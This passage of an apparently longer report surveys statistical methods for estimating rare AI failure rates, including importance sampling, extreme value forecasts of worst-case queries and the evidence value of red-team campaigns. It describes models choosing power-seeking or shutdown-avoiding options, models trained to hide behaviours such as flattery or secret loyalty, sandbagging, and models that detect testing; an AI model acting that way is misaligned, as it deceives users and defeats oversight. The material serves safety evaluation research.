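Parulekar and Liu developed a new splitting method and tested it using Wu and Hilton's models, inputs and true probabilities. The method works on activations instead of text because activations are continuous and can be changed in small steps, which is hard to do with text. The score is the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor, and each level narrows the gap until the target token ranks first.

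When the scoring penalized underestimates and overestimates equally (α = 1.5), the splitting method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the method of recombined activations on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates more (α = 2), recombined activations did better, because that method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling, which had come first under Wu and Hilton's adjusted scoring, often returned zero for those tokens.

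A regulator worried about catastrophes might prefer the less accurate method because its estimates tended to be too high. But that tendency was only observed in these small models, and nothing in the method prevents the next estimate from being too low.

The splitting method needs a formula for how activations are usually distributed, and Parulekar and Liu fit one with heavier tails than the bell curve. A poor fit made some estimates far too low, most clearly for hexadecimal inputs. The program may also reach activations that no text could produce. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

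### How weighted ensemble sampling performed

In an October 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues tested their method on TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters. They counted a story as a failure if an automated classifier scored it as toxic. For one opening, plain sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a reference failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000. They then gave each method 14,336 samples per run and repeated the runs with about 40 random seeds.

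The table gives the average estimate and the spread (standard deviation) between runs, both per 100,000 stories. Plain sampling with the same budget would have a spread of about 2.9, by the formula for independent trials.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, grouping by activations and later by toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouping by toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
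| Weighted ensemble, random grouping | 2.14 | 7.00 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns a proposal | 1.37 | 4.31 |

Only the first method in the table beat plain sampling, and it did about as well as plain sampling would with twice as many samples. Grouping by toxicity score alone did badly, probably because the first few words of a story are a poor guide to whether it will turn toxic. Activations seem to contain earlier clues. Even with the best grouping, the spread of the estimates was larger than the rate, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

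Liu and colleagues also compare each average with the reference and report errors as small as 1%. Such a close match is partly luck, because the reference is based on 13 toxic stories and so has a relative error of about 28%.

Angell and colleagues designed their method around chatbots' tendency to refuse, which a model trained on children's stories lacks. Its poor result on that model therefore does not contradict their own tests, but it suggests that the 10- to 20-fold saving depends heavily on the model and the type of failure.

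Liu and colleagues ran a second comparison on chatbots with requests from StrongREJECT. Each method had 1,024 samples per run and the reference had 10,000. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five runs:

| Type of request | Reference | Weighted ensemble | Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% |
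| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

These failures are common enough to show up in a plain test. On average, 1,024 answers would contain about 27 failures for the disinformation request, 39 for the hate request, and only two or three for the illegal goods request. Plain sampling would have been about as precise as weighted ensemble sampling for the first two requests. For illegal goods, weighted ensemble sampling had less than half the spread of plain sampling.

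In their most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues prepared each method to look for very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples to estimate the failure rate under the wider definition. Angell and colleagues' method had been within about 3% of the reference rate for the original failures. For the widest definition, it estimated 12 in 100,000 when the reference rate was 29 in 100,000, which is 58% too low. This is the same problem as in the invented example with two kinds of failure, since the proposal had made only the most toxic stories common. The best versions of weighted ensemble sampling stayed within about 2% of the reference rate. Preparing a new proposal for the wider definition would probably have reduced the error in Angell and colleagues' method, but testers would do that only if they knew what they had missed.

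### What access do testers need?

The methods differ in how much of the model a tester must be able to see or change:

| Method | What is random | Models tested | Rates with a reference to check against | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Input | 1 to 4 layers | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Weights, to calculate which tokens favour the target, and the probability of each input |
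| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Input | 1 to 4 layers | Same | Activations and the final layer's weights |
| Splitting in activation space (Parulekar and Liu) | Input | 1 to 4 layers | Same | Same |
| Importance sampling with a steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Output | Five chatbots, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters | About 1 in 10,000 and above | Weights, activations and token probabilities |
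| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Output | 33 million to 8 billion parameters | About 1 in 100,000 on the small model, 0.25% to 3.8% on Llama | Activations for the best version, otherwise only partial answers that the model can continue |
| Sampling from tilted distributions (Dorman and colleagues) | Output | 8 million parameters | Rates that 4 million plain samples can reach | Completions only |

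An outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot can therefore use only the basic version of the last two methods. The developer, or an evaluator with access to the model's internals, could use all of the methods. None of these experiments involved a frontier model or an agent. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to long conversations, but every extra turn multiplies the weight by another ratio, so the weights would vary even more.

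The acceptable rate in the earlier health-message example was eight in a billion. Only the experiments on tiny models predicting a single token have checked estimates in that range.

### A point estimate or a bound?

All these methods produce point estimates, and Parulekar and Liu state that theirs are not certified bounds on harmful behaviour. Plain tests allow exact bounds because each trial counts as either 0 or 1, so the failure rate p alone determines the probability of each result. With importance sampling, that probability also depends on the weights, including those of failures that never appeared in the sample.

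An unbiased estimate of the failure rate that can't be negative gives a lower bound on that rate, but risk assessment needs an upper bound. Such an estimate can be 20 or more times the true rate in at most 5% of tests, so dividing it by 20 gives a valid 95% lower bound. For example, an estimate of one in 10,000 would give a lower bound of one in 200,000. No comparable rule gives an upper bound, because an unbiased estimate can be zero in nearly every test.

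Testers can get an upper bound on the failure rate by drawing some of their samples from the original model. Suppose they draw 5,000 answers from it and 5,000 from an unsafe version, and find no failures. For a kind of failure that the unsafe version never produces, only the 5,000 answers from the original model count, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3 / 5,000, or 0.06%. Importance sampling can measure failures that the unsafe version produces often, but for other failures, testers still have to rely on plain trials of the original model.

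Blending the two models, as Angell and colleagues do, ensures that the proposal can produce every answer the original can, so the condition for an unbiased estimate holds. But because they blend the models token by token, an answer of 100 tokens could have a weight as high as 2<sup>100</sup> with an equal blend. A sample of any practical size could still miss the failures with the largest weights.

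Repeating the whole procedure can give an approximate upper bound. Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted ensemble estimate follows the bell curve when the number of partial answers is very large. With 14,336 partial answers it clearly doesn't, because the estimate can't be negative and its spread exceeds its average. The average of 40 runs should come closer, and for the toxic stories it would give an approximate 95% upper bound of 1.8 in 100,000. Plain sampling of the same total number of stories, 573,440, would produce about seven failures and give an exact bound of 2.3 in 100,000. The improvement is modest and depends on the bell curve being accurate enough.

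### Checking an estimate when nobody knows the true rate

Testers can start with failures that are common enough to count, as Angell and colleagues did. If importance sampling agrees with plain sampling at a failure rate of one in 1,000, that is some reason to trust it at one in a million. This is still an extrapolation, because the rarer failures may be of a different kind.

Estimates can also be checked by using them to predict what ordinary sampling will find. For each request, Angell and colleagues took the rewording that importance sampling rated most dangerous and drew 100 plain samples for it. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording rated most dangerous. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. The high estimates therefore corresponded to real weaknesses, but this method can't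 check low estimates. When an estimate is low, testers will usually find no harmful answers even if the true rate is a hundred times higher.

The weights should average 1 across all samples, including the harmless ones. An average well below 1 means that the proposal is missing a substantial part of what the original model does. But if the proposal misses only a failure with a probability of 0.00005, the expected average falls by 0.00005, which is too little to notice.

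Statisticians also calculate an effective sample size, which drops when a few large weights dominate, but it can be misleading too. In Liu and colleagues' toxic-story experiment, random grouping had an effective sample size of 4,085, compared with about 750 for the other methods, yet 91% of its runs gave an estimate of zero.

Dorman and colleagues went further than the others in measuring uncertainty. They estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to a rule that favours difficult text. They ran it with several strengths of this preference, then reweighted the results to recover the original probabilities. Many of the hardest texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and a developer could use these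 examples to build a filter.

Dorman and colleagues give 96% confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling their independent runs. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimate than those from plain sampling. To check whether the program had run long enough, they recalculated everything from the first half of each run. Some estimates for the rarest events changed by nearly their full value, so they concluded that these estimates were probably right only to within an order of magnitude. They also warn that the intervals may not contain the truth 96% of the time.

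Checking whether a method's upper bounds are calibrated would require many cases with known answers. Wu and Hilton's benchmark could provide them, since it has 256 tokens for each of 24 combinations of model and input type. The method would have to give an upper bound for every token, and testers could count how many of the bounds were at or above the measured probability. Passing would show that the method was calibrated for single tokens from tiny models, but not that it would be calibrated for harmful answers from a large chatbot.

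## Can a small test forecast the worst failure of a large deployment?

Importance sampling can show that a query produces a harmful answer about once in eight million samples. But a large deployment receives millions of queries that nobody has tested, and a few may be far more dangerous than any in the test. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast how dangerous those few will be. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a 1,000-year flood from a century of records.

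### How the largest of many draws behaves

If F(t) is the probability that one draw is at most t, then the highest of n independent draws is at most t with probability F(t)<sup>n</sup>. When n is large, this is close to zero unless F(t) is very close to 1. The highest draw therefore depends almost entirely on the upper tail of the distribution.

Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of n draws follows one of three patterns as n grows. If the distribution has a very heavy tail, as personal wealth does, taking ten times as many draws multiplies the maximum by a roughly constant factor (the Fréchet type). If the values have a ceiling, the maximum approaches it (the Weibull type). The Gumbel type lies between these, and taking ten times as many draws adds a roughly constant amount to the maximum.

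If the tail is exponential, the threshold rises by exactly the same amount each time the share of draws above it falls tenfold. For example, if one draw in 100 exceeds 5 and one in 1,000 exceeds 6, then one in 10,000 exceeds 7. Plotting the logarithm of the share of draws above each value gives a straight line. Statisticians can fit this line to the largest values in a small sample and extend it to values too rare to appear in the sample.

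Many other distributions are of the Gumbel type, but for them the line is only an approximation, which gets worse the further the line is extended. On a bell curve, the top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the average and the top 0.1% starts at 3.09. A straight line through those points puts the one-in-a-billion level at 7.7, but the correct value is 6.0.

### A line through the ten highest scores

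Jones and colleagues apply this to elicitation probabilities. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, whereas the elicitation probability of a query also measures how close a query with only harmless answers came to producing a harmful one. They convert each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 4.6 for 99%.

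Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The main argument for expecting this type is an analogy with training, in which the logarithm of a language model's error tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow the same pattern. That is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line is right.

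The testers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They then want Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. This is probably a misprint. In the example below, the printed version would give the top 1% of queries a starting probability of 99.9% instead of one in a million.

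Suppose the slope a is −2 and the top 1% of queries starts at an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10<sup>−6</sup>. Moving to the top 0.1%, which is ten times rarer, raises the threshold score by log(10) / 2. This divides the 6 in the exponent by √10, or about 3.16.

| Share of queries | Lowest elicitation probability in that share | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.0001% |
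| Top 0.1% | 10<sup>−1.90</sup> | 1.3% |
| Top 0.01% | 10<sup>−0.60</sup> | 25% |
| Top 0.001% | 10<sup>−0.19</sup> | 65% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores make up the top 1%. Testers can therefore observe roughly the first two rows and have to forecast the others.

### Three risks from the same line

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The first is the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. They forecast it by converting Q(n) back into a probability. In the example, the forecast for 10,000 queries is 25%.

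The second is the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. They find it from the n at which the line reaches the threshold. In the example, about one query in 40,000 would produce the harmful behaviour more than half the time.

The third is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n queries once. They simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, from the test results for ordinary queries and from the line for the rarest ones.

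Only the aggregate risk corresponds directly to the failure rate p, where each trial is one answer. In the example, p is the average elicitation probability, about one in 10,000, so the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 answers is about 65%. More than 90% of the failures come from the 0.1% of queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a test of 1,000 queries would contain about one of these.

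If the failure rate were one in 10,000, testers who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would see no failures about 90% of the time, in which case the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%. The forecast can estimate a rate as low as one in 10,000 from the same queries, but testers have to measure an elicitation probability for each query and assume the line holds where they have no data.

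### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each, meant to draw out a particular piece of information. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the answer. They split the rest into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could compare each forecast with what the deployment set contained. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

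Sampling enough answers to all these queries would have taken too much computation. Instead, the researchers mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass through the model. For the behaviour frequency, they used the probability of the key word in that sentence.

In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Each question had two options, one of them misaligned. The researchers wrote about 100,000 versions of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) for different professions and tones. They treated each system prompt as a query, and defined the elicitation probability as the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

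They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set. The table gives the average errors as factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
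| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The baseline did badly because ordinary queries determine most of its curve, and they contain little information about the worst ones. Increasing the test from 100 evaluation queries to 1,000 cut the line's typical error for the worst query from a factor of about 105 to 22, but hardly changed the baseline's error.

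Forecasts of the worst-query risk made from the line were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, although the typical error was a factor of 47. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. A rate of 34% is somewhat cautious for a point estimate, but a developer who treated the forecast as a 95% upper bound would have been wrong about seven times as often as such a bound allows.

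The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look because many of the probabilities were already high in the evaluation set. Where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the model prefer the misaligned option, the forecast was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They also warn that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

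A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real failures. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for reusing the highest probability from the evaluation set. When the worst query's probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the line predicted this 75% of the time.

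### A later test with real users' prompts

All the models in these experiments date from 2024, and language models, not users, wrote all the queries and system prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on eleven newer open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. It used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. The unwanted behaviour was a reply that began with an offensive word.

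The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. An offensive first word is a mild failure and a crude measure, but the result is evidence that the method does not generally err on the safe side.

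Schwarzer and Niekum attribute one part of the forecast's error to chance, which would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but the top score in a sample is typically rarer than that. This makes the line rise too fast and the forecast too high on average. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they looked.

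Another part comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if the true tail is lighter than the line, as in the bell-curve example, and too low if it is heavier. The direction of the error can change with the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum tested one small model for offensive first words and forecast the worst result among ten times as many prompts. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000.

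The most dangerous error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test missed. In one of the two researchers' experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while 891 deployment prompts have a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains no attacks, a line fitted to its scores describes only ordinary prompts. The researchers point out that no forecasting method can fix this if the scores on common inputs carry little information about the rare ones.

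Missing scenarios are still a problem for this method. It doesn't require a list of the kinds of dangerous query, but the sample has to include the kinds that will matter most in deployment. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries on a subject in much the same way, so 1,000 of them were probably a good guide to the other 99,000, but queries from real users are more varied.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune the model so that its highest scores fall on the line, and they block changes that would do this by making it riskier. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error shrank by a little less than half. An earlier attempt on those prompts ruined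 the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A model trained on a risk score may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

### Forecasts without a line

Angell and colleagues made forecasts for unseen queries without assuming any shape for the tail. They took the 7,725 rewordings of harmful queries for which they had estimated elicitation probabilities, and split them at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

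1 − F(τ)<sup>n</sup>

If one evaluation query in 500 has an elicitation probability above 10%, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. The forecasts agreed well with results on the deployment set at several thresholds.

This was an easy test, however, because the rewordings came in groups of 25, so nearly every deployment query had close variants in the evaluation set. The deployment set was also little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. For any threshold above the highest probability in the evaluation set, F(τ) is 1 and the formula gives a risk of zero, no matter how many queries follow. The formula can therefore estimate how often known levels of danger will recur, but it can't forecast a query worse than any the testers have seen.

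Angell and colleagues' more useful contribution may be their importance-sampling estimates. They criticise the use of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words, and suggest using their estimates in the straight-line forecast. That would also help with fitting the line, which requires ten queries with elicitation probabilities above zero. With 100 sampled answers, a query that fails once in 1,000 times usually gets an estimate of zero.

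### How far can the line reach?

Jones and colleagues give no confidence interval for the forecast, although they list uncertainty estimates as future work. Ten scores are few for such a long extrapolation. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best unbiased estimate of how fast the scores rise has a typical error of about a third. In the worked example, the true starting probability for the top 0.01% was 25%. Testers who knew the starting point of the top 1% exactly would forecast 5% if they estimated the rise as a third too slow, and 53% if they estimated it as a third too fast.

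If the tail is straight, the random error has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, so statisticians could calculate an interval, though it would be wide. For a forecast from 44 prompts to 891, Schwarzer and Niekum's figures imply a typical error equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25. The interval would also cover only random error, so it would be too narrow if the tail curved or the test had missed a kind of query. Using more than ten scores reduces the random error but includes more ordinary queries, for which the straight line may not hold.

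The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Forecasts of extremes are especially sensitive to differences between the two. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, given a large enough deployment. Testers who knew that high scores would be at most ten times as common in real use could allow for this by making the forecast for ten times as many queries. But they would need a reason to believe in that limit, and attackers who adapt to the model's answers could exceed it.

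The experiments checked forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 test queries to the earlier estimate of 125 million health messages a day means extending the line across five powers of ten. Also, a kind of query that appears once in ten million messages would probably not have appeared even in their sets of 100,000.

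When the forecast extends that far, the assumed shape also starts to determine the result. The score rises without limit as the elicitation probability approaches 100%, so any line with a negative slope predicts that a large enough deployment will contain a query that fails almost every time. That may be true of many chatbots, but if a safeguard kept every query's elicitation probability below 1%, the line would still predict such a query, and a small test could not reveal the ceiling.

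Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, which avoids the longest extrapolations. A developer could measure elicitation probabilities for a sample of real queries, refit the line as the sample grows, and forecast only the next stage of the deployment. Each stage would test the previous forecast, and a rising maximum elicitation probability could warn the developer before the first serious failure. This would work best for failures that build up gradually across queries, since a rare kind of query with a very high elicitation probability could still cause harm the first time a user sent it.

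## What can adversarial testing say about a failure rate?

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail, so that developers can find them before users do. Because the search is deliberate, its results are hard to convert into a failure rate. If a red team succeeds in 30% of its attempts, ordinary users will not see failures 30% of the time, because they aren't trying to cause them. If the team finds nothing in 1,000 attempts, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts were neither random nor independent.

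### Three uses for a red team's results

The simplest use of adversarial testing is to prove that a failure exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that much red teaming aims only at this kind of "existence proof", which can reveal dangers nobody had listed. Kaur treats such a proof as evidence about whether the model can produce the failure at all, not how often it does. If a testing procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of that failure by about 100. A test that finds no failure barely changes those odds when the failure is rare, because a model capable of it would probably pass too.

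Adversarial testing can also estimate how often a specified kind of attacker succeeds. Each trial is then a request or a whole campaign, and testers have to specify the attacker's skills, access and budget (in money, time or attempts) as carefully as they would specify the distribution of inputs in an ordinary test.

Red-team prompts could also serve as the proposal distribution in importance sampling, since they make failures common. But reweighting the results requires knowing how often each prompt occurs in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they had defined the input distribution, but nobody knows how often users will send a prompt that a red team has invented.

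A cruder correction multiplies the failure rate for one type of prompt by how often that type occurs. Suppose one type of attack succeeds 20% of the time, and a developer's logs show that one message in 10,000 is an attack of this type. These attacks then add 0.2 × 0.0001, or 2 in 100,000, to the failure rate per message. This is a lower limit on the overall rate, because it leaves out all other failures. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend combining benchmark results with estimates of prevalence in this way. They calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in deployment.

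### What does an unsuccessful campaign show?

Since a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, five independent campaigns without a success give an upper bound of 45%, at 95% confidence, on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 campaigns without a success.

Kaur asks a narrower question, which takes fewer campaigns to answer: is the model unsafe or acceptable, given a definition of each? Let q<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a campaign finds harm if the model is unsafe, and q<sub>0</sub> the probability that it finds harm if the model is acceptable. A run of n campaigns without a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the same likelihood ratio as n clean prompts, with q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub> in place of the two failure rates:

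[(1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

n × log<sub>2</sub>[(1 − q<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)]

Suppose q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1. A campaign finds nothing 10% of the time against an unsafe model and 90% of the time against an acceptable one. One campaign that finds nothing therefore divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Someone who started at even odds would now put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%. If an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to provide the same amount of evidence.

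Now suppose q<sub>0</sub> is 0.85. A campaign finds nothing 10% of the time against an unsafe model and 15% of the time against an acceptable one, so each empty campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5. Five empty campaigns divide the odds by 7.6, which is 2.92 bits of evidence and less than one campaign provided before. If q<sub>0</sub> were 0.9, the same as for an unsafe model, no number of empty campaigns would help distinguish an acceptable model from an unsafe one.

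The red team breaks 90% of unsafe models in every case, so a report that gave only this success rate would make the cases look equally informative. Kaur chose the values for illustration and did not measure them for any real red team.

A successful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by q<sub>1</sub> / q<sub>0</sub>, which is 9 when q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1 but only 1.06 when q<sub>0</sub> is 0.85. A red team that can break almost any model therefore provides little information about which models are unsafe, although developers may still want to fix the failures it finds.

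### Testing the red team on known models

To measure q<sub>1</sub>, testers need a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe. Without one, a campaign that finds no failures could mean that the model is safe or that the red team is bad at finding them. Anthropic, for example, has released a model with a hidden objective that automated red teaming did not uncover. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

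*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of controls among the work discussed here. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent questioned each model in 16 runs with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

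The success rate depended heavily on the tools and on how the researchers made the control. The last column of the table shows how much one run in which the agent found nothing would reduce the odds that a model has such a behaviour, if the agent never raised a false alarm (q<sub>0</sub> = 0).

| Tools and models | Success rate (q<sub>1</sub>) | One empty run divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 1.6 |
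| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 2.4 |
| Best tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 7.5 |

The models that were easiest to catch had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations were harder to catch, and the best tools helped much less with them. A developer who tested a red team only on the easiest controls would therefore overestimate how much evidence of safety a campaign provides when it finds nothing. Nobody knows which group a naturally unsafe model would resemble.

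Some hidden behaviors are much harder to detect than others, so an average success rate can overstate how much repeated testing helps. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Suppose a red team catches half of all unsafe models 90% of the time and never catches the other half. An unsafe model would then escape five campaigns about 50% of the time. If the team's average success rate of 45% applied to every model, that figure would be only 5%. More campaigns by the same team would not help, because the team would keep missing the same models.

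A further risk is that the control behaves normally under test while the model of interest detects that it is being tested. In that case, q<sub>1</sub> is lower for the model of interest than for the control.

Measuring q<sub>0</sub> is harder because it requires a model that testers already know is acceptable, and the purpose of the test is to find out whether a model is acceptable. Researchers have tried several substitutes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, on models that deliberately underperform, includes three harmless models with odd habits that might raise false alarms. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* checks that an agent looking for differences between two models reports none when they are identical.

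Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, compared ten models that they had instructed to behave oddly with the same models without the instruction. Their automated test clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, where the test worked properly but the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Using the ordinary model to measure q<sub>0</sub> for self-promotion would have put q<sub>0</sub> close to q<sub>1</sub>.

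Kaur suggests using an upper bound for an unknown q<sub>0</sub>, which gives a lower limit on the evidence from an empty campaign. For the same reason, an unknown q<sub>1</sub> should be replaced with a lower bound. Suppose a red team breaks an unsafe control in nine of ten campaigns and an acceptable one in none of ten. With these observed rates, an empty campaign against a new model divides the odds that it is unsafe by ten. But the 95% lower bound on q<sub>1</sub> is 61%, and the 95% upper bound on q<sub>0</sub> is 26%. With those values, an empty campaign divides the odds by only 1.9. Automated red teams can run enough campaigns to bring the bounds closer to the observed rates, which human experts can rarely do.

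### How large is the attacker's budget?

Published red-team results are usually attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that such a rate is generally the share of goals an attacker achieves, such as obtaining help with a phishing website, rather than the share of attempts that work. An attacker can therefore raise the rate by making more attempts.

Researchers re-examined a comparison in which a new attack achieved 89% of its goals and an older one 31%. The new attack had 392 answers per goal, any of which could count as a success, while the older one had a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. In their own experiment, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 160 undisguised requests from a version of Llama 2, and 83% of the requests produced at least one success. The best of 17 attacks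 in an earlier study achieved 88% on that model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, but the result suggests that much of the apparent effectiveness of some attacks comes from repeated attempts.

Even when a success rate comes with a stated number of attempts, it is ambiguous unless readers know how many of those attempts had to succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. If a request has a 50% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 99.9% of the time and ten successes 0.1% of the time. The 99.9% figure is the relevant one for someone seeking instructions for a weapon, because they need only one success.

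Measuring what a persistent attacker can do is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast success at 1,000 attempts per request from 100. They assume that each request has its own probability of success per attempt, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, then for large numbers of attempts

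S(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n / N)<sup>a</sup>

The exponent a comes from the fitted curve, and a larger value means success rises faster. Suppose 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.4. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the remaining 20% by 10<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 0.4, which leaves about 8%. The forecast success rate for 1,000 attempts is about 92%.

Feng and colleagues also give a confidence interval. If the estimate of a has a standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval in this example runs from 90% to 94%. But the formula treats the 80% as exact. Their test set has 159 requests, and chance in which requests were chosen could alone move that figure by about six percentage points either way. The interval is therefore too narrow for a claim about harmful requests in general.

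In tests with three automated attackers, two models and two judges, the forecast was wrong by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler calculation that takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability. The simpler calculation gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding, so its forecasts are too low.

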